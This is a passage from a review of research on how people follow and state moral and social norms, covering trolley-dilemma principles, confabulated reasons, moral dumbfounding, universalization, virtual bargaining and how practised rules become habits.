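- *Intention*: harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than the same harm foreseen as a side effect.
- *Contact*: harm through physical contact is worse than the same harm without contact.

Each test used a pair of stories that differed in only one respect. In one story, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body will slow it and save five people. The test of the action principle pairs this story with one in which Jeff could stop the man from falling but doesn't. The test of contact pairs it with one in which Frank pushes the man with his hands. Another test pairs it with one in which Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there, so the man's death is a side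 effect rather than a means.

The 332 participants, volunteers on a website, rated the conduct in 32 such stories from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The researchers then showed each participant up to five of the pairs again, side by side, using only pairs in which that participant's ratings had followed the principle. They reminded participants which story they had judged more permissible and asked them to explain why. The researchers coded 526 explanations, each of which could fall into more than one category.

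| | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a significant difference in the predicted direction | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average difference in rating, smallest to largest pair | 0.26 to 1.69 | 0.24 to 1.12 | 0.10 to 1.07 |
| Gave a difference that could account for their ratings | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a principle that did not fit their own ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
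| Said they were unsure or could not explain | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that the difference mattered morally | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Claimed a slip, or assumed facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

The principles clearly describe the average ratings, but many people may still rate both stories in a pair the same or opposite to the prediction. The paper does not report what share of people rated each pair as predicted. In the pair with the strongest effect, an action pair, the average difference was 0.84 standard deviations. If the differences between each person's two ratings followed a normal curve, about 80% of people would have rated that pair as predicted. In the two weakest intention pairs, the average difference was 0.15 standard deviations, which would put the share at only about 56%.

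Four out of five explanations were adequate for action, but fewer than one in three were for intention. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for the size of the gap in ratings, so it wasn't just that people found bigger gaps easier to explain. Coders agreed well about which explanations were adequate but much less about which ones failed to fit the ratings, so the figures for that second category are shaky.

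The 81% probably overstates how many people already knew the action principle. Participants had the two stories side by side and could see by comparing them that one man pulls a lever and the other doesn't. Cushman and colleagues accept that some may have worked out the principle only when asked, and they consider the method better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it. The side-by-side presentation makes the result for the intention principle stronger. Those stories differed only in whether the death was a means or a side effect, and most participants could not name that difference even though they had just responded to it.

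Contact is the odd case because people found the difference fairly easily, but some then rejected it. One participant thought that pulling a line must have been deceptive because it seemed more passive than pushing a man, and now found that view hard to justify. If a norm needs a community that demands it, then "don't harm people by touching them, even where you might harm them from a distance" may be a bias that people would like to be rid of rather than a norm. A researcher cannot tell which it is from the average ratings alone.

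### Reasons that people make up

Nearly a third of the explanations for intention and contact appealed to a slip of the mouse or to facts that were not in the story. Some participants may really have pressed the wrong button, but slips should have been equally common for all three principles, because the stories were similar and some belonged to more than one pair. Instead, these explanations came up in 9% of all pairs of judgements for intention and for contact, and 5% for action. The researchers conclude that people invented some of these explanations because they had no better one.

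Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had collected many cases of this kind in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In the best known, shoppers were shown four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but the share of shoppers who chose each one rose from left to right (12%, 17%, 31% and 40%). Shoppers talked about the knit or the feel of the fabric. None mentioned position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it had affected their choice.

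Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no access to the process that led to a choice. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible one in their culture's shared theories about why people do things. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Their stocking experiment, in which shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs, is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. A shopper who works from left to right may really find that the last pair feels best, and be wrong only about why. Still, her answer would mislead anyone trying to predict her choice from a different row.

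If this happens with norms, a norm that someone states may accurately describe what they follow, or it may be what people in their culture usually say. The two often match, because people also learn much of their conduct from what others say. They differ in cases like the footbridge, and a listener cannot tell which kind of answer they have heard from how confident the speaker is.

### Moral dumbfounding

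Jonathan Haidt's work made people's inability to give reasons for their moral judgements widely known. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports interviews with about 30 students about stories meant to offend without involving harm. In one, Julie and her brother Mark have sex once while on holiday, using two kinds of contraception. They enjoy it and keep it secret. The interviewer answered each objection from the story, pointing out that there could be no pregnancy, that nobody would find out, and that the two felt closer than before. Many students gave up one reason after another but still condemned the act. For comparison, the students also discussed whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, a case where the researchers expected judgement to follow reasoning more closely.

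Cushman and colleagues point out that the students could not say *why* incest between siblings is wrong, but they could easily state the norm that brothers and sisters must not have sex, so it is an explicit norm in the sense used here. To find an implicit norm, a researcher has to show that people's judgements follow a distinction they can't state, as with the distinction between means and side effects. Dumbfounding concerns the reasons behind a norm, and people would be equally unable to give reasons for many explicit norms, such as the one about which side of the plate the fork goes on.

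There is also some doubt about how common dumbfounding is. Haidt's study appeared only as a departmental report, and for years it was the only direct evidence, according to the doctoral thesis *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* (2018). In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that most people do not believe the story. People may accept that Julie and Mark come to no harm in the story but still think that sex between siblings is likely to damage a family, which is a reason for their judgment even if the interviewer refuses to accept it.

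*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* illustrates real dumbfounding with an example. Cassie refuses a can of tuna, and her only worry is that the fishermen may have killed dolphins. Bernie knows they didn't, and Cassie trusts him completely and shares all his factual beliefs. If she still refuses because it "just doesn't feel right", she is dumbfounded, because she has no reason left. Royzman's team therefore set aside participants who doubted that the act they were judging was harmless, or who held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone. Of 53 people, they found one who was clearly dumbfounded.

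In *Searching for Moral Dumbfounding* (2017), Cillian McHugh and colleagues found higher rates of moral dumbfounding with a looser test, counting people who admitted they had no reason for their judgment or only repeated that the act was wrong. In interviews about four stories, 17% of responses were admissions and 9% were bare repetitions. When participants could choose "I have no reason" on a computer, 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample did so. Including bare repetitions in the written answers raised these figures to 32% and 24%.

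Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a reason. Royzman's participants chose their reasons from statements the researchers had written, and agreeing with a statement doesn't prove that it produced the judgement. The shoppers, for example, would probably have agreed that a good knit matters. McHugh's test can instead miss real reasons, because a person who can't find words in front of an interviewer may have a good reason that comes to mind later. The two sets of figures are consistent with some dumbfounding, but much less than Haidt's famous study of students suggested.

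### Moral grammar

If people follow the intention principle without being able to state it, something in them must distinguish means from side effects. John Mikhail proposes that people have an unconscious moral grammar, partly innate, similar to the grammar in Chomsky's account of language. It analyses an act and then applies precise rules like those of criminal law. One rule prohibits intentional battery, meaning harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to. Another, the principle of double effect, permits an act with a bad side effect if the person doesn't intend the harm, the good outweighs it and there is no better option.

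In Mikhail's account, the mind puts the events of a story in order of time, works out which caused which, and marks each effect as good or bad. It then assumes that the person was trying to achieve the good effect. Anything on the causal path to that effect is a means, and anything that branches off is a side effect. In Evan's case, the lever drops a man, the boxcar hits him and slows down, and five people survive. The collision is on the path to saving them, so Evan has committed intentional battery. In Dennis's case, the lever saves people by diverting the boxcar. The man's death is on a branch off that path, so the principle of double effect may excuse it.

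People would do this without noticing, just as they parse sentences without noticing. The theory explains why participants could respond to a distinction but not report it. It also predicts that the distinction should affect judgements about unfamiliar stories, which it did in all six intention pairs, whether the danger was a fire, a shark or a leaking chemical. If the grammar is partly innate, people everywhere should judge alike. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), a large web survey that Mikhail co-authored, found judgements consistent with double effect and little variation by gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. This is only modest evidence of universality, because people who answer moral quizzes in English on the internet have a good deal in common.

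Mikhail also argues that adults can't teach children a rule they can't state, so children must have some innate basis for learning it. But children can learn from seeing which acts get people into trouble, and the experiments on inferring rules from violations suggest that they would need few examples. Evidence that children know the distinction before they have seen any relevant examples would be more convincing, but it is hard to get.

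Two findings count against a single grammar with its own moral rules. The first is that the three principles were not equally hard to state, as they should be if one hidden mechanism produced them all. Mikhail could answer that the rules are equally hidden, and that a missing action is easier to spot in a story than a difference in causal paths. The second finding is harder for him to answer. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinctions between action and omission and between means and side effect also affect nonmoral judgements, and they argue that these judgements carry the effect over into morality. People may see Evan as more of a cause, or as intending the death more, before they apply any moral rule. Their moral judgements would then fit the principle of double effect even though the mind contains no such principle. The learned values for acts that Cushman later proposed would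 produce the same pattern.

### Learning an artificial grammar

With real norms, nobody knows exactly what a person has learned or from which cases. Arthur Reber avoided this problem in 1967 by inventing the rules himself. He had people memorise strings of letters without telling them that a grammar, a small diagram, determined which letter could follow which. Then he told them there were rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They got nearly four out of five right, compared with half for guessing, but could say very little about the grammar. Reber concluded that they had learned abstract rules unconsciously.

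A much simpler grammar shows why others disagreed. Suppose every string that starts with T must end in V, every string that starts with P must end in X, and only S's may come in between. The participants study TSV, TSSV, PSX and PSSX. Some might learn the rule, and others might only remember which pairs of letters they saw together: TS, PS, SS, SV and SX.

| New string | Someone who knows the rule | Someone who knows only the pairs |
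|---|---|---|
| TSSSV | Accepts | Accepts |
| TVSS | Rejects | Rejects, because TV and VS are new |
| TSSX | Rejects | Accepts |

Both would get full marks on a test of strings like the first two, and an experimenter might credit both with the rule. The experimenter could tell them apart only with the third string. Pierre Perruchet and Chton Pacteau found in 1990 that people who had studied only pairs of letters could sort strings from a grammar like Reber's almost as well as people who had studied whole strings. Other researchers, following Lee Brooks, found that people accept new strings partly because they resemble ones they remember. The best evidence for Reber's view is that people still do somewhat better than chance when the experimenter replaces all the letters with new ones, so that familiar pairs no longer help. But they may just notice that a new string has the same pattern of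 repeated letters as an old one.

In 1994 David Shanks and Mark St John reviewed this work and doubted that the knowledge was unconscious. They set two conditions for claiming that knowledge is unconscious. Under the *information criterion*, the test of awareness must cover the knowledge that produced the performance. If people relied on pairs of letters, their inability to describe the grammar doesn't show that they were unaware of what they used. Under the *sensitivity criterion*, the test must detect everything a person consciously knows. An open question such as "What were the rules?" is a poor test, because people leave out whatever they are unsure of or think too trivial to mention. In an experiment by Don Dulany and colleagues, participants underlined the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the underlined parts were enough to explain how well they had sorted the strings.

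Shanks and St John concluded that hardly any study met both criteria. Some later experiments found that people sort items better than chance even when they say they are guessing, though a cautious person may call a weak hunch a guess. For norms, the dispute over consciousness matters less than the two criteria. Someone can be aware that a remark at a funeral felt wrong and still be unable to state a general rule. A researcher who asks people for the rule may also be asking about something they never used.

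### Why someone might fail to state a norm

So far, three explanations have come up for how people follow norms they cannot state. They may have a stored rule that they cannot access through introspection, as Mikhail believes. They may have no rule and rely only on similarity to past cases, as critics of Reber believe. Or an outside analyst may be able to state a rule that fits what people do although they cannot state it themselves, as Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson did for conversation. The analyst's rule can be accurate whether people have a stored rule, remembered cases, or only simple tendencies that together produce the pattern. It therefore competes with the other two explanations only when someone assumes that the rule is in people's heads, a confusion Heyes warns about in the dispute over stored rules.

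The test for a hidden rule, as for any stored rule, is how people judge unfamiliar cases. The intention principle partly passes. It held across very different stories, but the average difference ranged from 0.24 to 1.12 points, and an all-or-nothing rule doesn't obviously explain that variation. Perhaps only some people follow the rule, or people cared more about the dangers in some stories than in others. Adjective order may be a better candidate for a hidden rule, because native speakers are confident about word combinations they have never heard.

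If people follow a rule they cannot state, asking them for it is useless, but a researcher can recover it as Cushman and colleagues did, by writing pairs of cases that differ in one respect and collecting verdicts on them. A modest number of well-chosen pairs may be enough, and the resulting statement of the rule should hold in new situations. The reasons people give for their verdicts can be left out, or kept as a record of how the community likes to describe itself.

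Much of the work on artificial grammars supports the view that people judge new cases by their similarity to past ones, which also suits norms such as how solemn to be at a funeral. A collector should distrust any short statement of such a norm, even one that everyone accepts, because it summarises only the cases people happen to have met. "Be solemn" fails at the funeral of a comedian who asked for jokes. It would be safer to collect many cases with a verdict on each, note where the verdicts become inconsistent, and collect more when an unfamiliar case turns up. The order of the cases also matters, because each one may influence the next answer.

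For norms of timing and distance, the only explicit rule available may be one an analyst has written. The collector therefore has to watch people, or let them demonstrate the norm by moving a chair or marking a scale. Garfinkel's method of breaching norms also helps, because a breach can reveal an expectation that no one would have thought to mention. The typed lists of library norms described earlier would miss these norms.

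An analyst who has found a rule can ask the people it describes whether they accept it. They may recognise and accept it, as students of grammar sometimes do, or they may reject it, as some of Cushman's participants rejected the contact principle even though their judgements followed it. Observation alone would have recorded a norm there, when it may be just a habit of judgement. But an analyst who relied only on what people said would have missed the intention principle in most participants, although their ratings followed it.

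## How people judge that a rule does not apply

People cannot fully state when a norm stops applying. Anyone in a deli can say that customers wait their turn, but nobody could list everyone who may go straight to the counter. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues suggest that a customer who drops his soup spoon can probably ask for another without queueing, and that a customer who wants a glass of tap water usually can too. A customer who wants a soda should probably queue, even if serving him would delay the others no more than serving the first two would.

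Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) explain in *When rules are over-ruled* why no rule could include all its exceptions and still be useful. An office rule about which printer paper to buy when a client needs printouts by Tuesday would not help with a different deadline or with other supplies. "Maximize profits" always applies but gives hardly any guidance about which paper to buy. Workable rules fall between these two in specificity, so they sometimes give the wrong answer in cases nobody foresaw.

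People might remember exceptions along with the rule, as a regular at the deli might remember seeing others fetch spoons. Experiments on exceptions therefore need some cases that participants are unlikely to have seen before.

### Jumping the queue

Awad and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to skip a queue in one of three places: a deli (12 reasons), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). At the deli, one person was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, another had just fasted for 24 hours for a colonoscopy, and another had come to repair the oven. Participants said whether each person could go ahead and rated, from −50 to +50, how much worse or better off cutting in would leave the first, middle and last people in line, the line as a whole, and the person who cut in. They also judged how things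 would go if everyone in that situation cut in.

Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were not applying a simple rule, which should have produced nearly unanimous answers. An amended rule, that people may cut in unless they want the main thing the queue is for, also failed to explain the variation. But averages don't show how each person decided. If half the participants apply a strict rule that allows cutting in a given scenario and half apply a strict rule that forbids it, approval will be 50% even though no one judged by degrees.

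The worse participants rated the effects of cutting in, the less often they approved of it. Their verdicts were most strongly linked to their answers about everyone in that situation cutting in. The benefit to the person cutting in made no detectable difference. This is odd, because only need separates the diabetic customer from one who just wants a sandwich. Perhaps the question failed to measure need, since some participants answered as though cutting in hardly helped the person. *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes a second set of queue scenarios, judged by 403 people, that avoids this problem by varying how badly off the person would be if they had to wait. The scenarios also vary whether the person has already queued and whether they got what they queued for. For example, a customer whose apple turns out to be rotten has queued but has not got what they queued for.

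To model the judgements, Awad and colleagues built a network with three layers: the facts of the scenario, a person's estimates of the effects, and the verdict. The facts can affect the verdict directly, which they interpret as fast thinking, or through the estimates, which they interpret as slow thinking. Location seemed to have a direct effect, because participants judged the airport scenarios differently from the rest. However, the reasons for cutting in also differed by location. A flight that leaves in 20 minutes has no real equivalent at a deli, so the difference in judgements may have little to do with the location itself.

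In a short summary with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that their model predicted people's verdicts better than standard machine-learning methods did. Because the model's inputs included each person's own ratings of the effects, its success shows that ratings and verdicts are systematically related, but not which came first.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

The question about everyone cutting in comes from research on *universalization*, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents a model of this. The answer depends on how many people would do the act if they saw nothing wrong with it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but universalization doesn't count against becoming one, because everyone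 is already free to do so and few people want to.

The clearest cases are *threshold problems*, in which an act does no harm until too many people do it. Suppose a powerful new fishing hook comes on the market, and a lake can support up to seven people who use it. An eighth would wipe out the fish. The model gives the probability that someone will call using the hook acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(τ × [U(0) − U(n)] + β))

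U(0) is how well things go for everybody if nobody uses the hook, and U(n) is how well they go if everyone who wants to use it does. τ sets how strongly the difference between U(0) and U(n) affects the judgement, and β sets how far people lean towards yes or no when there is no difference.

Levine and colleagues compared this model with others. One is based only on the actual effect of a single person using the hook. A pessimistic version assumes that everyone interested will end up using it, and evaluates the effect of one more user. The table applies all three models to the lake, using invented values for U (0 for up to seven users and −1 for more), τ (2) and β (−1).

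| Model | Comparison | 3 interested | 7 interested | 10 interested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalization | Nobody uses the hook, or everyone interested does | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Actual outcome | Nobody uses the hook, or one person does | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Pessimistic outcome | Everyone interested uses the hook, or one more person does | 73% | 27% | 73% |

Only universalization makes the act wrong whenever too many people would like to do it, even if none of them ever will.

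In the first experiment to test this, John is one of 20 holidaymakers fishing in a lake, and he asks the others about the hook. In one version, none of them wants to use it. In the other, they all do, but each has decided against it out of concern for the fish. Either way, John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so he can use it without doing any harm. In a second experiment, the others always fish traditionally and don't know about a threshold. The conditions differ in whether the fish could die out. Because the others show the same restraint in both conditions, this experiment tests whether people are only deferring to a norm they infer from that restraint. In a third, John runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it, but would never hurt his own business.

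| What varied | Approved of John's act when universal freedom would be harmless | Approved when it would be harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the others wanted the hook | 76% | 44% |
| Whether the fish could die out | 93% | 51% |
| Whether the others wanted the oil (tour boat) | 71% | 42% |

A simpler explanation for the first result is that John takes advantage of people who hold back for the common good. The same explanation could cover the second, because his extra fish depend on the others keeping to their old hooks. It fits the tour boat less well, because his profit there doesn't depend on anyone's restraint, yet approval fell by about as much. Even there, he allows himself something the others have given up. Universalizing may be how people notice that kind of unfairness, in which case the two explanations would be compatible.

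Most participants did not universalize. When 350 people judged the same case with six different numbers of interested fishers, 55% approved every time and 18% disapproved every time. Approval among the other 27% fell mainly at the threshold, whether the fish started to suffer at four users or at ten. The model fitted these answers well with the same τ and β for both thresholds, and fitted them better when the researchers replaced their assumed values for U with another group's ratings of how things would go. However, this good fit applies only to a minority, whom the researchers selected because their answers varied. They also excluded half of the 700 original participants for failing questions about the story, such as whether anyone else would use the hook.

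People readily recognise universalization as a principle, unlike the distinction between means and side effects. When Levine and colleagues showed participants a menu of reasons why various acts were wrong, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of their answers about threshold problems. They accepted "because that harmed someone" in only 20%. Choosing a reason from a menu is easier than producing one, but people may still be able to state a general way of finding exceptions even though they could never list the exceptions.

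The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people seldom reason like this without training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children aged 4 to 11 about Jimmy, who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. In their answers to the first story they heard, children were less willing to let him take it if all the other children wanted rocks too. The effect was small and did not depend on age. Most of the children who heard both versions gave the same answer twice. Of the rest, 26 changed their answer in the direction the theory predicts and 11 in the opposite direction.

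### What the neighbour would agree to

The review *Contractualist Moral Cognition* observes that universalizing is close to asking what everyone could agree to. People can also ask what one particular person would agree to. Someone who takes a little coffee from a colleague's desk may reason that the colleague would say yes, since next week the colleague could be the one taking coffee.

*Virtual bargaining* means imagining how such a negotiation would end. Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater developed the idea to explain how people coordinate without talking. Suppose two players must choose the same option or get nothing. Option A pays the first player 10 and the second 9, and option B pays them 1 and 11. Both can see that the first player would never agree to B, so both choose A.

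Levine and colleagues applied this to rule-breaking in their 2024 paper, using a story unusual enough that participants were unlikely to have a ready-made answer. A wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking the neighbour. Each of 360 participants saw one offer, from $100 to $1 million, or a version in which Hank must comply to save his son's life. They then judged ten kinds of damage, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Another 100 people said how much Hank would want if the stranger asked to do the same things to Hank's own property. For each kind of damage, the researchers set the neighbour's likely demand at a sum that would satisfy nine out of ten of these people.

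If people never break property rules for gain, neither the offer nor the demand should affect approval. If they merely think worse damage is a worse violation, only the demand should matter. In fact both did. Leaving out the threat to the son, the researchers estimated

log odds of approval = constant + 0.136 × log(offer) − 0.212 × log(demand)

The damage counted for about one and a half times as much as the money, whereas the two coefficients would be the same size if only the ratio of the offer to the demand mattered. Of all participants, 59.7% rejected every case they saw. Without these participants, the damage counted for about five times as much as the money among the remaining 123 (0.359 against 0.073). Dropping them probably exaggerates the gap, because each person saw only one offer, so those who remained in the $100 group were people whom even $100 could persuade. The figures support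 some kind of weighing, but one in which the neighbour's loss counts for more than it would in a simple comparison of sums.

Someone who only added up everyone's gains and losses would also approve more often when the offer was large and the damage small. The researchers therefore asked participants how much of the offer Hank owed his neighbour. Many said half, which is also a common result in bargaining games. Others chose roughly enough to compensate for the damage, or the whole offer if it was too small to cover that.

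A second experiment separated agreement from general goodwill. The stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint the house of Steve, whom Hank has never met and can't contact. Hank has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. If Hank should share the money because he cares about people whose houses are the wrong colour, he owes Carol as much as Steve. Of 163 participants, 42.3% said he should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7% said he should refuse the offer. About 10% said he should pay both Steve and Carol, and nobody said he should pay only Carol. Only 1.8% said he should give the money to charity, which would probably do the most good.

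This is strong evidence that people think Hank owes something to the person he wrongs. It is weaker evidence that they imagine a negotiation, because a rule such as "pay for the damage you do" would also single out Steve. That rule does not explain why so many people favoured an even split, though some of them may just consider half a fair share.

### Approximating agreement at different costs

Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman bring these findings together in *Resource rational contractualism* (2024). *Contractualism* is a family of moral theories that judge acts by what the people affected would agree to. In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the ideal as bringing everyone together to negotiate under perfect conditions. People can rarely do that, so they approximate the result with whatever method is worth the time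 and effort. Following a rule takes almost no effort, imagining what the others would agree to takes some thought, and asking them takes time and may be impossible. Greene's theory sets two processes against each other, but this one treats rules and calculations of consequences as low-effort ways of approximating the same standard. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that standard for AI systems too.

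Suppose a woman is abroad and her neighbour wonders whether to do something in her garden. Following the rule to leave other people's property alone gives the wrong answer in 20% of such cases. Imagining what she would say takes £1 worth of effort and gives the wrong answer in 8%. Ringing her costs £20 in time and disturbance and gives the wrong answer in 1%, perhaps because the line is bad. The expected cost of each method is the cost of using it plus the chance of a mistake multiplied by the cost of a mistake.

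| Question | Cost of a mistake | Follow the rule | Imagine her answer | Ring her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick her ripe tomatoes before they rot? | £5 | **£1.00** | £1.40 | £20.05 |
| Take in her garden furniture before a storm? | £100 | £20.00 | **£9.00** | £21.00 |
| Have a leaning tree felled? | £2,000 | £400.00 | £161.00 | **£40.00** |

With these figures, thinking about her answer is worthwhile once a mistake would cost more than about £8, and a phone call is worthwhile above about £271. How unusual the case is also matters. If the rule were wrong half the time about tomatoes, then even with only £5 at stake, following it would have an expected cost of £2.50, and the neighbour would do better to think for a moment.

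The neighbour needs some idea of these numbers before choosing a method, and working them out also takes thought. In 2020, Levine and colleagues raised a version of this problem when they asked how people know which way of judging to use in each case. An unusual detail or a large sum may prompt people to stop and think, but none of the experiments on Hank or the lake tested what prompts them to do so.

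*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that effort alone cannot explain which method people use, partly because judgements learned in a model-free way continue to influence them. The results for Hank support this objection. Participants had no need to hurry and some were considering a million dollars, yet most of those offered money rejected every case. A defender of the theory could reply that neighbours would agree on a strict rule because they benefit from trusting one another never to touch their property. But if a strict answer counts as a low-effort approximation and a flexible one as a higher-effort approximation, no pattern of answers could count against the theory. The theory would be easier to test if researchers first estimated how much effort each method takes and how often it errs, and then predicted the point at which people would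 switch.

People also may not regard bargains as fair. A tenant with nowhere else to live might agree to almost any rent, and many people would still call the rent unjust. "Perfect conditions" for a negotiation must rule out such pressure. The theory then needs an account of which advantages people think a bargainer may use, and people's answers may draw on fairness norms they already hold.

### The words of a rule and its purpose

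Sometimes people disagree about whether a rule covers a case at all. Philosophers of law have long used the rule "no vehicles in the park" to discuss this. H. L. A. Hart argued that a rule's wording is at least sometimes enough to settle whether it applies. Lon Fuller replied that nobody can interpret a rule without considering its purpose, and asked whether this one would forbid local patriots to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. If the rule is meant to keep the park quiet and safe, the truck violates its wording without defeating its purpose. Galloping a horse through the crowd would defeat that purpose, even though a horse is not a vehicle.

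Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) investigated how ordinary people decide such cases in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. Overall, the wording of a rule influenced participants' judgements about whether someone had broken it more than its purpose did. Moral purposes affected their answers under conditions that favoured spontaneous judgement, while conditions that favoured analysis made them keep more closely to the text.

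This conflicts with the account of queue-jumping, in which fast thinking applies the rule and slow thinking finds the exceptions. The conflict arises partly because Struchiner and colleagues asked whether someone had broken a rule, whereas the queue studies asked whether it was all right to cut in. A person can consistently say that the truck breaks the rule and that the council should allow it. Careful thought may help people separate the two questions and use only the rule's text to decide whether it was broken.

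Even so, the result shows that people can look past the wording of a rule without deliberating. A cashier who hands over a clean spoon without a pause, for example, has applied an exception automatically. Awad and colleagues did not measure how quickly participants noticed exceptions, and they say more evidence is needed to show that universalization is a slow process.

### Does imagined agreement cause the judgement?

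A person's ideas about agreement could predict their verdicts without causing them. In the queue study, someone who already approved of the man with the spoon might for that reason have said that it would do no harm if everyone did the same. Having people rate the effects before giving a verdict, rather than afterwards, did not change the verdicts. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already considered the effects when deciding. But one would expect the same result if people's views of the effects had no influence on their verdicts.

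The lake experiments are better evidence of a cause. Changing the number of interested people or the threshold changed participants' verdicts, so these facts affect what people think John may do. The experiments do not show how they affect it, and participants may not have imagined a world in which everybody used the hook.

Levine and colleagues tested virtual bargaining by varying how likely an agreement was while keeping the money and the damage the same. Some participants read that Hank's neighbour was very reasonable and would probably agree to have his house painted, while others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse, even if he thought it would leave him better off. More people told Hank to accept and share the money when the neighbour was reasonable, but with 145 participants the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The researchers called the results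 inconclusive and ran a larger replication, reported in the same article, which should carry more weight. Even a clear effect would not show whether people simulate a negotiation or just think that Hank should respect what he knows of his neighbour's wishes.

Le Pargneux (2021) used a game with real payoffs instead of imaginary cases. Players could not communicate, but they acted as if they had been able to agree on what to do. This makes it less likely that people express concern for agreement only on questionnaires, but the evidence is again about what people chose, not how they reached the choice. An experimenter could test the process by giving participants a demanding memory task while they judge Hank's case. The task should make them apply the rule more often if they have to simulate a bargain to find an exception, but it should make little difference if they recognise exceptions at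 once.

It is not known how far these results hold across cultures. The adults in the studies of queues, the lake and Hank came from Mechanical Turk, and the researchers recruited the children in a Boston park. In one sample for Hank's story, 98% of participants considered English a primary language. Levine and colleagues therefore propose only that people can think about hypothetical agreements, and that the participants' culture accepts this as a way to decide whether to break a rule. In a culture where people expect permission to be given in person, someone might predict the neighbour's answer correctly and still think it wrong to act on the prediction.

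Researchers could repeat the lake experiment in several countries and check whether the threshold lowers approval in each. This would be a stronger test than comparing average approval between countries, because people who reason in the same way may expect different bargains. The researchers would also need to change Hank's story, because in some places the neighbour's consent might not be enough without that of his parents or the rest of the street.

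## How norms pass between explicit and implicit form

An explicit norm can become habitual and stay as explicit as before. A new cashier at a deli may have to ask the manager whether a customer who has dropped his spoon can get another without queueing. A few months later she hands over clean spoons without hesitating, but she can still tell the next new cashier what the manager told her. Practice has changed how she applies the norm, and perhaps how her mind stores it. The norm becomes implicit for her only if she forgets what the manager said and keeps handing over spoons. Even then, she might work out a rule by noticing what she does.

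### Practising a rule

The classic experiments on how practice makes a task automatic studied letter searches rather than norms. In 1977, Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider had people search rapidly changing displays for consonants from B to L while ignoring consonants from Q to Z. After 2,100 trials, people found the targets quickly and with little effort. The researchers then reversed the rule, so people had to find the letters they had been ignoring. The participants could have recited the new rule, but they needed nearly 1,000 trials to do as well as they had as beginners.

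People learned to search for letters automatically only when each letter was always a target or always a distractor. When letters switched roles between trials, searching stayed slow and effortful however long people practised. If norms work the same way, "stop at a red light" should become automatic easily, because the right response hardly ever changes. A norm about when to interrupt one's manager gives much less consistent practice, so people may have to keep thinking about it for years.

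The experiments do not show what happens to the original rule. Gordon Logan proposed in 1988 that people who apply a rule also store a memory of each case and its answer, and eventually remember the answer before they can work it out. In a later test with Stuart Klapp, people checked sums such as A + 2 = C, where C is the letter two places after A. At first they counted through the alphabet, so larger numbers took them longer. After enough practice the size of the number no longer affected their speed, but they had to count again when the researchers introduced new letters.

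On this account, the driver at the red light has both a rule and a habit, and the habit covers only familiar cases. John Anderson proposed instead that practice turns the stated rule itself into a fast procedure that leads straight from the rule's conditions to the action. The two accounts lead to different predictions if the cashier's manager told her that customers can replace anything they drop, and so far they have dropped only spoons. When somebody drops a straw, she should have to stop and think if she has stored cases, but should respond at once if she has turned the rule into a procedure.

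### When an instruction and experience disagree

A person who starts with a stated rule also learns from experience, which may contradict the rule. In *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009) had people choose repeatedly between symbols with different probabilities of reward, after falsely telling them that a particular symbol had the highest or lowest probability. People's choices followed the instruction even though the outcomes contradicted it.

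The researchers considered two ways this could happen. The striatum, a brain region that learns from rewards, might learn the true payoffs while the prefrontal cortex, which represents the instruction, overrides it at the moment of choice. Alternatively, the instruction might distort the learning itself by making wins with the recommended symbol count for more and losses for less. The best-fitting model was of the second kind, which they call a "confirmation bias".

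A simple version adds one number, b, to the model-free equation. For the recommended symbol, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss,

after a win: new Q = old Q + α × b × (1 − old Q)

after a loss: new Q = old Q − (α / b) × old Q

If b is 1, the instruction has no effect. If b is 2, α is 0.1 and the current value is 0.50, a win raises the value to 0.60 but a loss lowers it only to 0.475. Over many trials, the value settles around the point where the expected rises and falls cancel out. For a symbol that wins with probability p, this means

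p × b × (1 − Q) = (1 − p) × Q / b

and therefore

Q = p × b² / (p × b² + 1 − p)

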